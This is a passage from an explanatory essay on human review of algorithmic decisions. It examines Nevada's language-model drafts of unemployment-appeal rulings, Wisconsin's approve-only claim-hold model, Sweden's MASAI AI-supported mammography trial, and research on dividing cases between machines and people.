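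The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, so a scoring company there could again argue that the lender alone decided. The British test also focuses on what the lender's staff do. Suppose a loan officer signs 200 automated refusals a day, spending about two minutes on each, and never changes one. Her involvement is hardly meaningful, so all 200 applicants keep the right to ask for a proper human review. If she phones ten of them and approves their loans, the lender can argue that she considered the other 190 just as carefully, although nobody phoned them. If a court accepts this, those 190 people lose the right to a review.

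## Unemployment appeals drafted by a language model in Nevada

The British test of meaningful human involvement would be hard to apply to unemployment appeals in Nevada. An official called a referee still holds the hearing and signs the ruling. After the hearing, a Google language model reads the record, finds the relevant law and drafts the decision, including the reasons. The referee knows the case much better than a loan officer who has seen only a score, but she no longer has to decide the case herself before reading the model's draft.

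### From the hearing to the ruling

Suppose Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) has refused benefits to the cook who left her job to care for her father, and she appeals. Under the old process, a referee would hear her and her employer, review the testimony and documents, look up the law and write a decision from scratch, normally within 30 days. A hearing can last up to five hours. Carl Stanfield, the agency's chief information officer, said in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that writing the decision took from 15 minutes to a day.

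The new process, as Stanfield and Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describe it, works roughly like this:

1. The referee holds the hearing on Zoom, and software transcribes it.
2. The transcript and the documents go into the system.
3. The system searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals for material that bears on the case.
4. The language model receives what the search found, along with the record, and drafts a decision to approve, deny or modify the claim.
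5. The referee checks the draft and the law it cites. If she agrees, she signs and issues it. If she disagrees, she revises it and DETR investigates the discrepancy.

The third and fourth steps are called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A language model working from its training alone can invent a plausible statute. Giving it the real text makes this less likely and lets the referee look up what it relied on. But the draft still depends on the search. If the search returns the rule on quitting without good cause and misses the one on sick relatives, the model may write a fluent refusal of the cook's claim. Researchers at Yale and Stanford tested commercial legal research tools of this kind and found that they gave false or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Those products date from 2024 and models have improved greatly since, so the figures are weak evidence about Nevada's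 tool today.

The design assumes that earlier referees decided their cases correctly, since the model draws on their rulings. It also assumes that the transcript and documents contain everything that matters. A transcript doesn't show how long a witness hesitated, and one misheard word can turn "I didn't quit" into "I did quit".

### A suggestion that comes with reasons

The software does the legal research in the referee's place and suggests an outcome. Its draft ruling is a more complete suggestion than the score a bail judge sees, because it gives the referee the outcome, the facts and the reasons together. A bail judge who sees a high score still has to decide what to do about it and why.

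Agreeing with the model's draft is much easier for a referee than disagreeing, because she only has to sign a draft she agrees with. If she disagrees, she has to rewrite part of the ruling, and DETR then looks into the difference. Those investigations can show DETR where the tool fails, but they also give a busy referee a reason to let a doubtful sentence stand.

Writing out the reasons for a decision helped referees check them. A referee who has to explain why she believes a restaurant manager over a cook may notice that the pay records contradict the manager. If the draft already contains an explanation, she has to go looking for the contradiction. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a government technology award, says the tool frees referees to concentrate on matters such as witnesses' credibility. However, to draft a ruling on a disputed resignation, the model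 has to choose between the two accounts based on the record, before the referee reviews the draft. DETR could ask referees to note whom they believe, and why, before they open the draft. That would take a few minutes and keep their first impression independent of it.

The arrangement also has strengths. Stanfield points out that the referee took part in the hearing, so she knows what to look for in the draft. A draft that arrives within minutes reaches her while she still remembers the testimony, whereas a referee who writes up a case three weeks later may have forgotten it. The tool may also find a provision she has never come across.

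### Results reported before the launch

It is hard to establish when Nevada started using the tool. In May 2025, Stanfield spoke as though it was already in use, telling Route Fifty that a task that used to take hours "now takes five minutes", with two minutes for the draft and three to five for the referee's check. The award entry later that year reported that the tool had cut decision times by up to 75%, made rulings more consistent and helped the agency exceed federal timeliness benchmarks. It gave no figure for consistency. It also reported that the Department of Justice had confirmed the improvement, although the Department of Labor sets the timeliness requirements for unemployment benefits.

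In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that DETR planned to start using the tool "in the coming weeks". Disappointing accuracy had delayed the tool since 2024. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said that teaching it to make accurate rulings was taking much longer than expected. The agency had been testing it on old appeals, which may be where the 2025 figures came from. Those tests can measure how fast the software writes, but they can't have sped up anyone's benefits.

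The tool accounts for little of the drop in the backlog it was meant to clear. Nevada had more than 40,000 appeals waiting in 2023. By September 2024, a month after the state approved the contract with Google, the number was below 5,000, according to Sewell.

The time savings also look smaller in the 2026 account. The draft takes five minutes and the review another 10 to 30, while a referee working alone needs between 10 minutes and several hours. A simple ruling may therefore take longer with the tool. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* gave the average in 2024 as three hours. At that length, taking 35 minutes instead would save about 80% of the time. So nearly all of the benefit comes from long, complicated cases, where a quick check is most likely to miss something. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents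 claimants, told Gizmodo that the hoped-for savings appear only "if the review is very cursory".

The tool now seems to be in use. *Wrong answers, faster*, a spring 2026 opinion article in The Nevada Independent, says that DETR has rolled it out at a total cost of $2.6 million. There seem to be no public figures yet on how it performs in live cases. State senator Dina Neal, who objects that claimants don't have to consent to its use, plans to reintroduce an AI oversight bill in 2027.

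### What 90% accuracy leaves to the referee

The contract requires that state workers judge nine out of ten of the tool's rulings correct, and DETR wants a somewhat higher rate. At 90%, 1,000 appeals produce 100 wrong drafts. What happens next depends on the referees:

| Wrong drafts that referees catch | Wrong rulings issued | Share of all appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 10 | 1% |
| 70 of 100 | 30 | 3% |
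| 40 of 100 | 60 | 6% |

The contract covers the 100 wrong drafts but says nothing about the catch rate, which makes a sixfold difference to the result. (The table also assumes that referees never spoil a correct draft. If they wrongly changed 2% of the other 900, that would add 18 mistakes to each row.)

A more accurate tool doesn't guarantee fewer wrong rulings. Suppose a tool makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and referees catch 70, so they issue 30 wrong rulings. An upgrade then raises accuracy to 95%, which leaves 50 mistakes, but referees who now rarely see a mistake catch only 15 and issue 35 wrong rulings. State senator Skip Daly warns of this kind of complacency, saying that people get used to such a tool and then get comfortable with it.

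Thirty wrong rulings is an improvement only if the referees made more mistakes than that on their own. If they used to get 40 in 1,000 wrong, the tool reduces errors only if they catch more than 60 of its 100. Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment systems at the Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that agencies should use such tools only if they have shown them to be "as good as or better than a human". DETR does not appear to have published an error rate for its referees.

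The 90% is also less impressive than it sounds, because most appeals fail. In Wisconsin, judges reversed 35% of the decisions that claimants appealed in 2019, according to figures in a Wisconsin Legislature audit report. If Nevada's share were similar and the referees were right, a program that rejected every claimant's appeal would be right 65% of the time. In 1,000 appeals, a program with 90% accuracy would produce 100 wrong drafts. If all 100 were in the cases of the 350 claimants who should win, 29% of those claimants would start with a draft against them. Agencies should therefore report separate error rates for appeals that should succeed and appeals that should fail.

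Some errors are also harder for a referee to notice. In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to use all of the documents. Sewell says that DETR has fixed both faults. A referee can catch a wrong citation by looking it up, but the draft doesn't show that a document was left out, so she has to remember that the cook handed in a letter from her father's doctor.

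### Facts that a court will not reopen

Missed documents matter especially because a court may be unable to correct the factual errors they cause. If the cook goes to court, the judge can correct a mistake about what the law means. But on questions of fact, the court can't replace the referee's judgement with its own, Elizabeth Carmona of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo. Courts defer on these questions because the referee, unlike the judge, heard the witnesses.

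Suppose Nevada law requires the cook to have asked her employer for leave before she quit (an invented rule, for simplicity). She testified that she asked in March, and the manager said he didn't remember. The model overlooks a text message that supports her and writes that she never asked. If the referee signs the draft, that sentence becomes a finding of fact. A court can generally reject a finding that nothing in the record supports, but this one would be much harder to overturn because the manager's vague answer gives it some support. The court would be deferring to the referee's impression of the two witnesses, even though the model chose between them after reading only the transcript.

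The cook may not suspect any of this. The opinion article says that claimants can't opt out and that it is unclear whether DETR will tell them about the tool. Matthew Dahl, a Yale researcher who worked on the study of legal research tools, adds that once a person has edited a model's draft, it can be hard to tell where an error came from. DETR could solve much of that problem simply by keeping the original draft, the passages the search retrieved and the referee's changes. The cook could then see that neither the draft nor the referee's changes mentioned her text message. These records would be a better audit trail than Citron found in Colorado or Texas, and better than most human decision-makers leave.

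### Wisconsin's approve-only tool

Wisconsin used Google's software on unemployment claims much earlier and restricted it differently. When its Department of Workforce Development (DWD) couldn't verify something in a claim, it placed a hold on the claim until someone looked into it. In late November 2020, 65,348 people were waiting for decisions on 98,915 holds. DWD hired Google and a subcontractor, SpringML, to build a model that predicted which holds staff would have removed.

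The developers used about 2.9 million holds that staff had resolved since January 2019. For each open hold, the model gave a prediction and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Staff considered only predictions above a threshold, either 0.7 or 0.8 depending on the type. They then proposed a batch to management with its projected error rate. If managers approved it, DWD removed those holds and the claims could proceed. Every other hold stayed in the queue for a person to examine. DWD says the model's results did not lead it to deny anyone benefits.

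*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Wisconsin official later said the AI had taught itself the state's eligibility rules and "made no mistakes". But DWD's own projected error rates ranged from 5.5% to 26.8% for the 169,257 holds it removed this way between December 2020 and June 2021. In one week in December, it removed 45,913 holds at a projected error rate of about 23%, so it expected to be wrong about more than 10,000 of them. Removing a hold doesn't always lead to a payment, so not all of those errors did.

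The state's auditors criticised DWD for setting no limit on the error rate that managers could approve. DWD also couldn't show that anyone had reviewed each person's circumstances, although federal guidance reserves decisions about eligibility for government employees. It had not adequately checked the model's accuracy after launch. The error rates were projections from a test in November 2020, not counts of actual mistakes.

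DWD replied that it had accepted higher error rates only to clear an exceptional backlog, and that by autumn 2021 the projected error rate was between 2.2% and 4.1%. It objected that checking a sample by hand would delay payments, but the auditors had suggested sampling holds that DWD had already removed, which need not delay any payments. DWD had also asked the Department of Labor to confirm in writing that the tool met federal requirements, but the Department of Labor declined, saying this was outside its role.

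DWD had a better argument against retraining the model on recent cases, though the auditors had not recommended doing so. The model would have resolved many of those cases itself, so it would be learning from its own output. Nevada may face the same problem, because according to the award entry, referees' decisions will help refine the AI. If signed drafts are added to the database of earlier appeals, any mistake a referee missed could become a precedent for later drafts.

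An approve-only rule prevents software from wrongly refusing claims. Claimants in Wisconsin also had some protection from later demands for repayment, because state law limits the recovery of overpayments caused by the department's own error. The unemployment fund bore most of the cost of the Wisconsin tool's mistakes, unlike in Michigan, where claimants bore the cost of errors by MiDAS.

The rule helps the people left in the queue less. A model trained on past decisions is likely to be least confident about unusual claims, so someone like the cook may wait while simpler cases go through. Staff may also start to treat a hold the software didn't remove as a bad sign. She would have trouble finding out why her claim was still waiting, since DWD refused a public-records request about its Google analytics, saying disclosure could undermine fraud detection (letter in MuckRock's *Google UI fraud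 data and policies*).

Nevada could not simply copy the rule for appeals, because employers appeal too, and they brought 2,474 of Wisconsin's appeals in 2019. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, software that automatically approves the worker's claim also automatically rejects the employer's case.

### Testing the referee and the draft together

Ho and colleagues argue that due process requires agencies to measure what such tools do, because nobody can properly apply the *Mathews* test if the agency has never measured its errors. They conclude that adopting AI that meaningfully affects people's benefits, without evaluating it, probably violates due process. They want agencies to measure their staff's accuracy without the tool, compare that with the results of using it, and keep checking after launch.

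They also insist that testing the software alone isn't enough. In 1989 the US tax agency, the IRS, tried out a system that guided telephone staff through taxpayers' questions. Preliminary results suggested accuracy had risen by 21 percentage points, but government auditors found that the agency hadn't considered whether staff used the system properly, or at all. When Connecticut introduced a program to prepare food-assistance renewals, decisions took longer on average. Officials thought poorly trained workers had distrusted the program and repeated its work, which is the opposite of automation bias.

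By this standard, Nevada's 90% requirement measures the wrong thing, because it covers the draft and not the final ruling. DETR could measure the rulings by randomly choosing which appeals get a draft, as the Dane County court did with its risk scores. Experienced referees could then decide the same cases again from the recordings, without knowing which had drafts. With about 750 appeals in each group, the agency would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 3% and 6%. It could also plant mistakes in drafts for closed cases and count how many the referees found. This would put nobody's benefits at risk, but referees who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual.

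Ho and colleagues admit that no existing law explicitly requires this kind of evaluation. They also worry that a heavy requirement could discourage agencies from replacing human processes that work badly and that nobody has evaluated either. Missouri's food-assistance agency, for example, denied people benefits for missing interviews that were almost impossible to arrange because the agency was short of staff. Ho and colleagues therefore propose requiring more testing when the stakes are higher and allowing small pilots without a full evaluation in advance.

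Evaluation gives an individual claimant less protection. If DETR found that 3% of its rulings were wrong, it might reasonably keep the tool, especially if referees alone had got 4% wrong. The cook's ruling could still be one of the wrong ones, and the study wouldn't identify it unless her appeal was in the sample. A low overall error rate can also hide a high one for a particular group, such as people who testify through an interpreter, unless the agency reports that group's results separately.

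If a test showed that the tool had been citing a repealed statute, DETR could find and reopen every ruling that cited it. DETR has no similar way to search for rulings that overlooked a text message, so the cook has to learn what the ruling left out and reach someone with the authority to review the facts again.

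## Breast screening in Sweden, where the division of work was tested in a trial

Nevada's contract sets an accuracy target for the software's drafts, not for the rulings that referees sign. Researchers in south-west Sweden measured the combined result when software took over part of the work of reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to look for breast cancer. In their trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), they randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to the new arrangement or the usual one, then counted the cancers that screening found and those that appeared later.

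### From two readers to one

In many European programmes, two radiologists examine every mammogram separately, because one may overlook a cancer that the other sees. They clear the woman or recall her for further tests, and can take difficult cases to a consensus meeting. Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that this doubles the work even though the vast majority of women do not have cancer. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

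Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the new arrangement:

1. A commercial program, Transpara, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads the examinations that score 1 to 9. Two read those that score 10, about 7% of the total in the trial.
3. The radiologist sees the score and reads the images. For scores of 8 or more, she then switches on marks that highlight suspicious areas.
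4. She clears the woman, recalls her, or refers the case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

The software replaced the second radiologist for more than nine in ten women. It also suggested where to look, but a radiologist still read every mammogram and made the decision.

The marks were hidden at first so that radiologists could form their own view, which Nevada's referees aren't required to do before reading a draft. The researchers deliberately showed the scores from the start, hoping for a "beneficial bias" that would make radiologists more alert when cancer was likely and less prone to false alarms when it wasn't.

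Radiologists used their own judgment alongside the software's scores. They were instructed to recall women in roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in this group. Recalling all of them would have sent about 400 more women for further tests, probably most of them needlessly.

The women also knew about the trial. Their invitations described it and let them refuse, which 172 of 106,106 did.

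### What the trial found

The 2025 publication covers the work of reading the mammograms and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) also covers the cancers that appeared afterwards.

| Result | With software (53,043 women) | Two radiologists (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
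| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In the MASAI trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Recalls also add to their workload. A Norwegian study, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimates that if recalls rose from 3.2% to 5.5% of women, the extra work would exceed the time saved by replacing one reader with AI. In MASAI, recalls rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%.

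### Why the later cancers matter most

Screening finds some cancers that would never have harmed the woman, and treating those does harm, so finding more cancers doesn't prove that an arrangement is better. The trial's main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There should be more of these if a single reader was missing dangerous cancers, and fewer if the extra cancers found at screening were dangerous.

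According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive. Some grow quickly or don't show on a mammogram, so better reading could not prevent all of them.

The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it. That is 12% fewer, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that the new arrangement would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it passed narrowly. The trial therefore showed that far fewer readings did not lead to many more missed cancers, but not that the software reduced them.

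The share of all cancers that screening caught rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. But this share can rise even if the extra cancers detected are harmless. If all 76 of them were harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, screening would still have caught 338 of 431 cancers, or 78%.

The types of cancer found are more reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Radiologists using the software found no more of the lowest-grade early growths, which are the most likely to be harmless. The group screened with the software also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), but these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

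### Other software, other countries, later years

MASAI tested the scores and marks together, so it can't separate their effects. It also provides no evidence for removing the remaining radiologist. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, a UK modelling study, concludes that replacing both readers would probably be the most cost-effective choice, but that is a different division of work and needs its own trial.

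Even a small change in the arrangement can affect accuracy. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the software gave the first opinion and a radiologist the second. Radiologists were more likely to correct a wrong opinion from the software than one from a colleague, the opposite of automation bias. Final accuracy was still lower with the software (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

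A software update can change the results too. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study, compared that version with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Updating the software therefore changes which women get a second reader, and the trial's figures may no longer apply.

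The trial took place at four Swedish sites that used one make of mammography machine and had a low recall rate by international standards. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they can't say whether the software worked equally well for different groups. In a country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, the software could not reduce the work by replacing a second reading.

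A trial that enrolled women for 20 months also cannot show what happens to radiologists' skills. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, so they had learned to read mammograms without the software. The gain in detection grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% overall, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have been learning to work with the software. But someone who always sees the scores while training, and reads far fewer mammograms, may never become as good as these radiologists at spotting what the software misses. The same question applies to Allegheny County's newer call screeners.

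### Spending human effort where it helps most

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) provide a general method for dividing such work in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. They argue that an organisation should decide what to automate by estimating how likely the machine and the human are to err on each case, not by asking which is better on average. It should then assign its limited human effort to the cases where that reduces error most.

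Let S be the cases that the machine decides alone and T the cases that people decide. For a case x, g(x) is the machine's expected error, and f(x, k) is the expected error of people who spend k units of effort on it, such as k readings. B is the total effort available. The task is to choose S, T and the effort for each case so as to:

> minimise [ sum of g(x) over S ] + [ sum of f(x, kₓ) over T ], with the sum of kₓ over T ≤ B

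Suppose there are four mammograms and time for four readings, with at most two readings per mammogram. The figures show the chance of a mistake and are invented.

| Case | Machine | One reader | Two readers | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 4% | Machine |
| B | 2% | 7% | 5% | Machine |
| C | 9% | 10% | 7% | Two readers |
| D | 20% | 18% | 10% | Two readers |
| Average | 8% | 10% | 6.5% | 5% |

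The machine has an average error of 8%, compared with 10% for a single reader. The best division leaves A and B to the machine and uses all four readings on C and D, which lowers the average error to 5%. This is better than having two people read every case, which would take eight readings. The time saved on A and B matters for C because one reader does worse than the machine on that case, but two do better. With time for just two readings, both should go to D, and the average error would rise only to 5.5%.

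Raghu and colleagues tested the idea on eye photographs that doctors use to detect damage from diabetes. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm 4%. The best division of the work between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no mistakes on roughly 40% of the images, but doctors were less likely to err on about 5% of the images.

It is hard to know in advance which cases should go to the machine and which to a doctor. The researchers had data that few agencies have, with several doctors' opinions on each image and an agreed answer to check them against. Even so, dividing the images by the true error rates worked much better than dividing them by predicted ones.

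MASAI followed the method only loosely. At least one radiologist read every case, and the software's score estimated the risk of cancer, not the risk of a mistake. An obvious tumour that scores 10 therefore gets a second reader, although any radiologist would see it, while a faint one that scores 4 gets only one reader.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used software to allocate a different scarce resource, MRI scans, among women with clear mammograms. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that among women the software rated as high risk, the rate of "early detection failure" in those who had the scan was less than a fifth of the rate in those who did not.

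### When people cannot tell which cases to hand over

In the MASAI trial, the software sorted the cases. In other settings, a person may have to decide which cases to give the machine without being able to tell which ones it handles badly.

Suppose 100 benefit claims look alike to a caseworker, but 80 come from people who had steady wages and 20 from people who did casual work. A program gets 1 of the 80 wrong and 8 of the 20, for a total of 9 errors. The caseworker, who phones every claimant, gets 8 of the 80 wrong and 2 of the 20, for a total of 10. Since she can't tell the two kinds apart, it makes sense for her to give the program all 100 claims. If she could tell them apart, she could keep the 20 casual-work claims and give the program the rest, which would reduce the total to 3 errors.

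Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, study how to design a machine for people in this position. In their model, a person sees only the category of a case, and either decides it or hands it to the machine without checking the result. They find that the machine that performs best alone can do far worse when working with a person than one built for the cases people hand over.

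In their worked example, people handle one of four categories perfectly and never delegate it. A machine designed for all four is less accurate on the other three because it has to accommodate that category. Redesigning it to ignore the category reduces the team's error by about 90%, although the new machine would do worse than the old one if it decided every case alone. An accuracy requirement like Nevada's could therefore favour the machine that works less well with people.

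Finding the best design is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every large problem. A designer can instead release a machine, see which cases people give it, retrain it for those and repeat. In simulations this often came close to the best design, but it can get stuck on a worse one. Vendors have an incentive to design a machine that attracts as many cases as possible. Such a machine can make the team's decisions worse, because people may hand over work they would have done better under another design.

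### Who pays for a missed cancer

If screening misses a woman's cancer in Sweden, she would normally claim compensation through her healthcare provider's insurance. The *Patient Injuries Act* (1996) gives patients a right to compensation for injuries during treatment and requires providers to insure against them. It also covers people who volunteer for medical research. The insurer Löf covers all of Sweden's regions and approves claims for about a third of the more than 20,000 injuries registered with it each year, according to its *If you are injured in healthcare*.

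She doesn't have to prove that the radiologist was negligent or find out whether the software was at fault, so she avoids the problem that defeated Cahoo's claims against Michigan's officials. The radiologist is also less of a moral crumple zone, at least financially.

She does have to show that the injury was avoidable. For a missed diagnosis, the assessors ask what an experienced specialist would have done, and that standard doesn't suit the new arrangement well. Suppose the software gives a faint tumour a low score and the only radiologist reading the images misses it, as many good radiologists would. A second reader might have caught it, but the claim could fail because no individual fell below the standard. If the software instead marks the tumour and the radiologist dismisses the mark, this looks careless in hindsight, even though radiologists must dismiss many marks to avoid false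 alarms.

It is less clear whether the region or its insurer could recover the money from the software company. Holmberg (2025) argues in *AI in Healthcare and the Liability Vacuum in EU Law* that the EU's AI Act is designed to prevent harm and leaves liability questions open.

### Why screening is easier to test than a court or a benefits office

The MASAI researchers could find out which women had cancer, because biopsies showed whether recalled women had it and the cancer registry recorded cancers that appeared later. Bail decisions have no equivalent of the registry, since nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Reading a mammogram also doesn't change whether a cancer is there, whereas an insurer that stops paying on the predicted day can make its prediction come true.

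People also agree on what counts as a mistake in breast screening. A biopsy can show whether a tumour is present, though doctors may disagree about whether it needed treatment. No comparable test exists for how long Eric Loomis's sentence should have been or how many hours of care Arkansas owed Ethel Jacobs. Researchers could measure whether two judges agree, but both could be wrong.

Even with more than 100,000 women, MASAI could barely rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers, because these cancers are rare. A large benefits agency has enough cases for a trial of this size, but a small court doesn't. Random assignment is also easier to defend when every woman's mammogram still gets a human reader and nobody knows which arrangement is better. Officials may be reluctant to let chance decide how they handle a legal claim, though Dane County's court used random assignment with its risk scores.

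Many welfare decisions still depend on facts that someone can check, and those parts can be tested as Ho and colleagues want. Before Australia sent out the letters, it could have taken a few hundred files, asked employers when the income was earned, and compared the real debts with the calculated ones. That would have shown, without a trial of 100,000 people, that averaged income was poor evidence of a debt.
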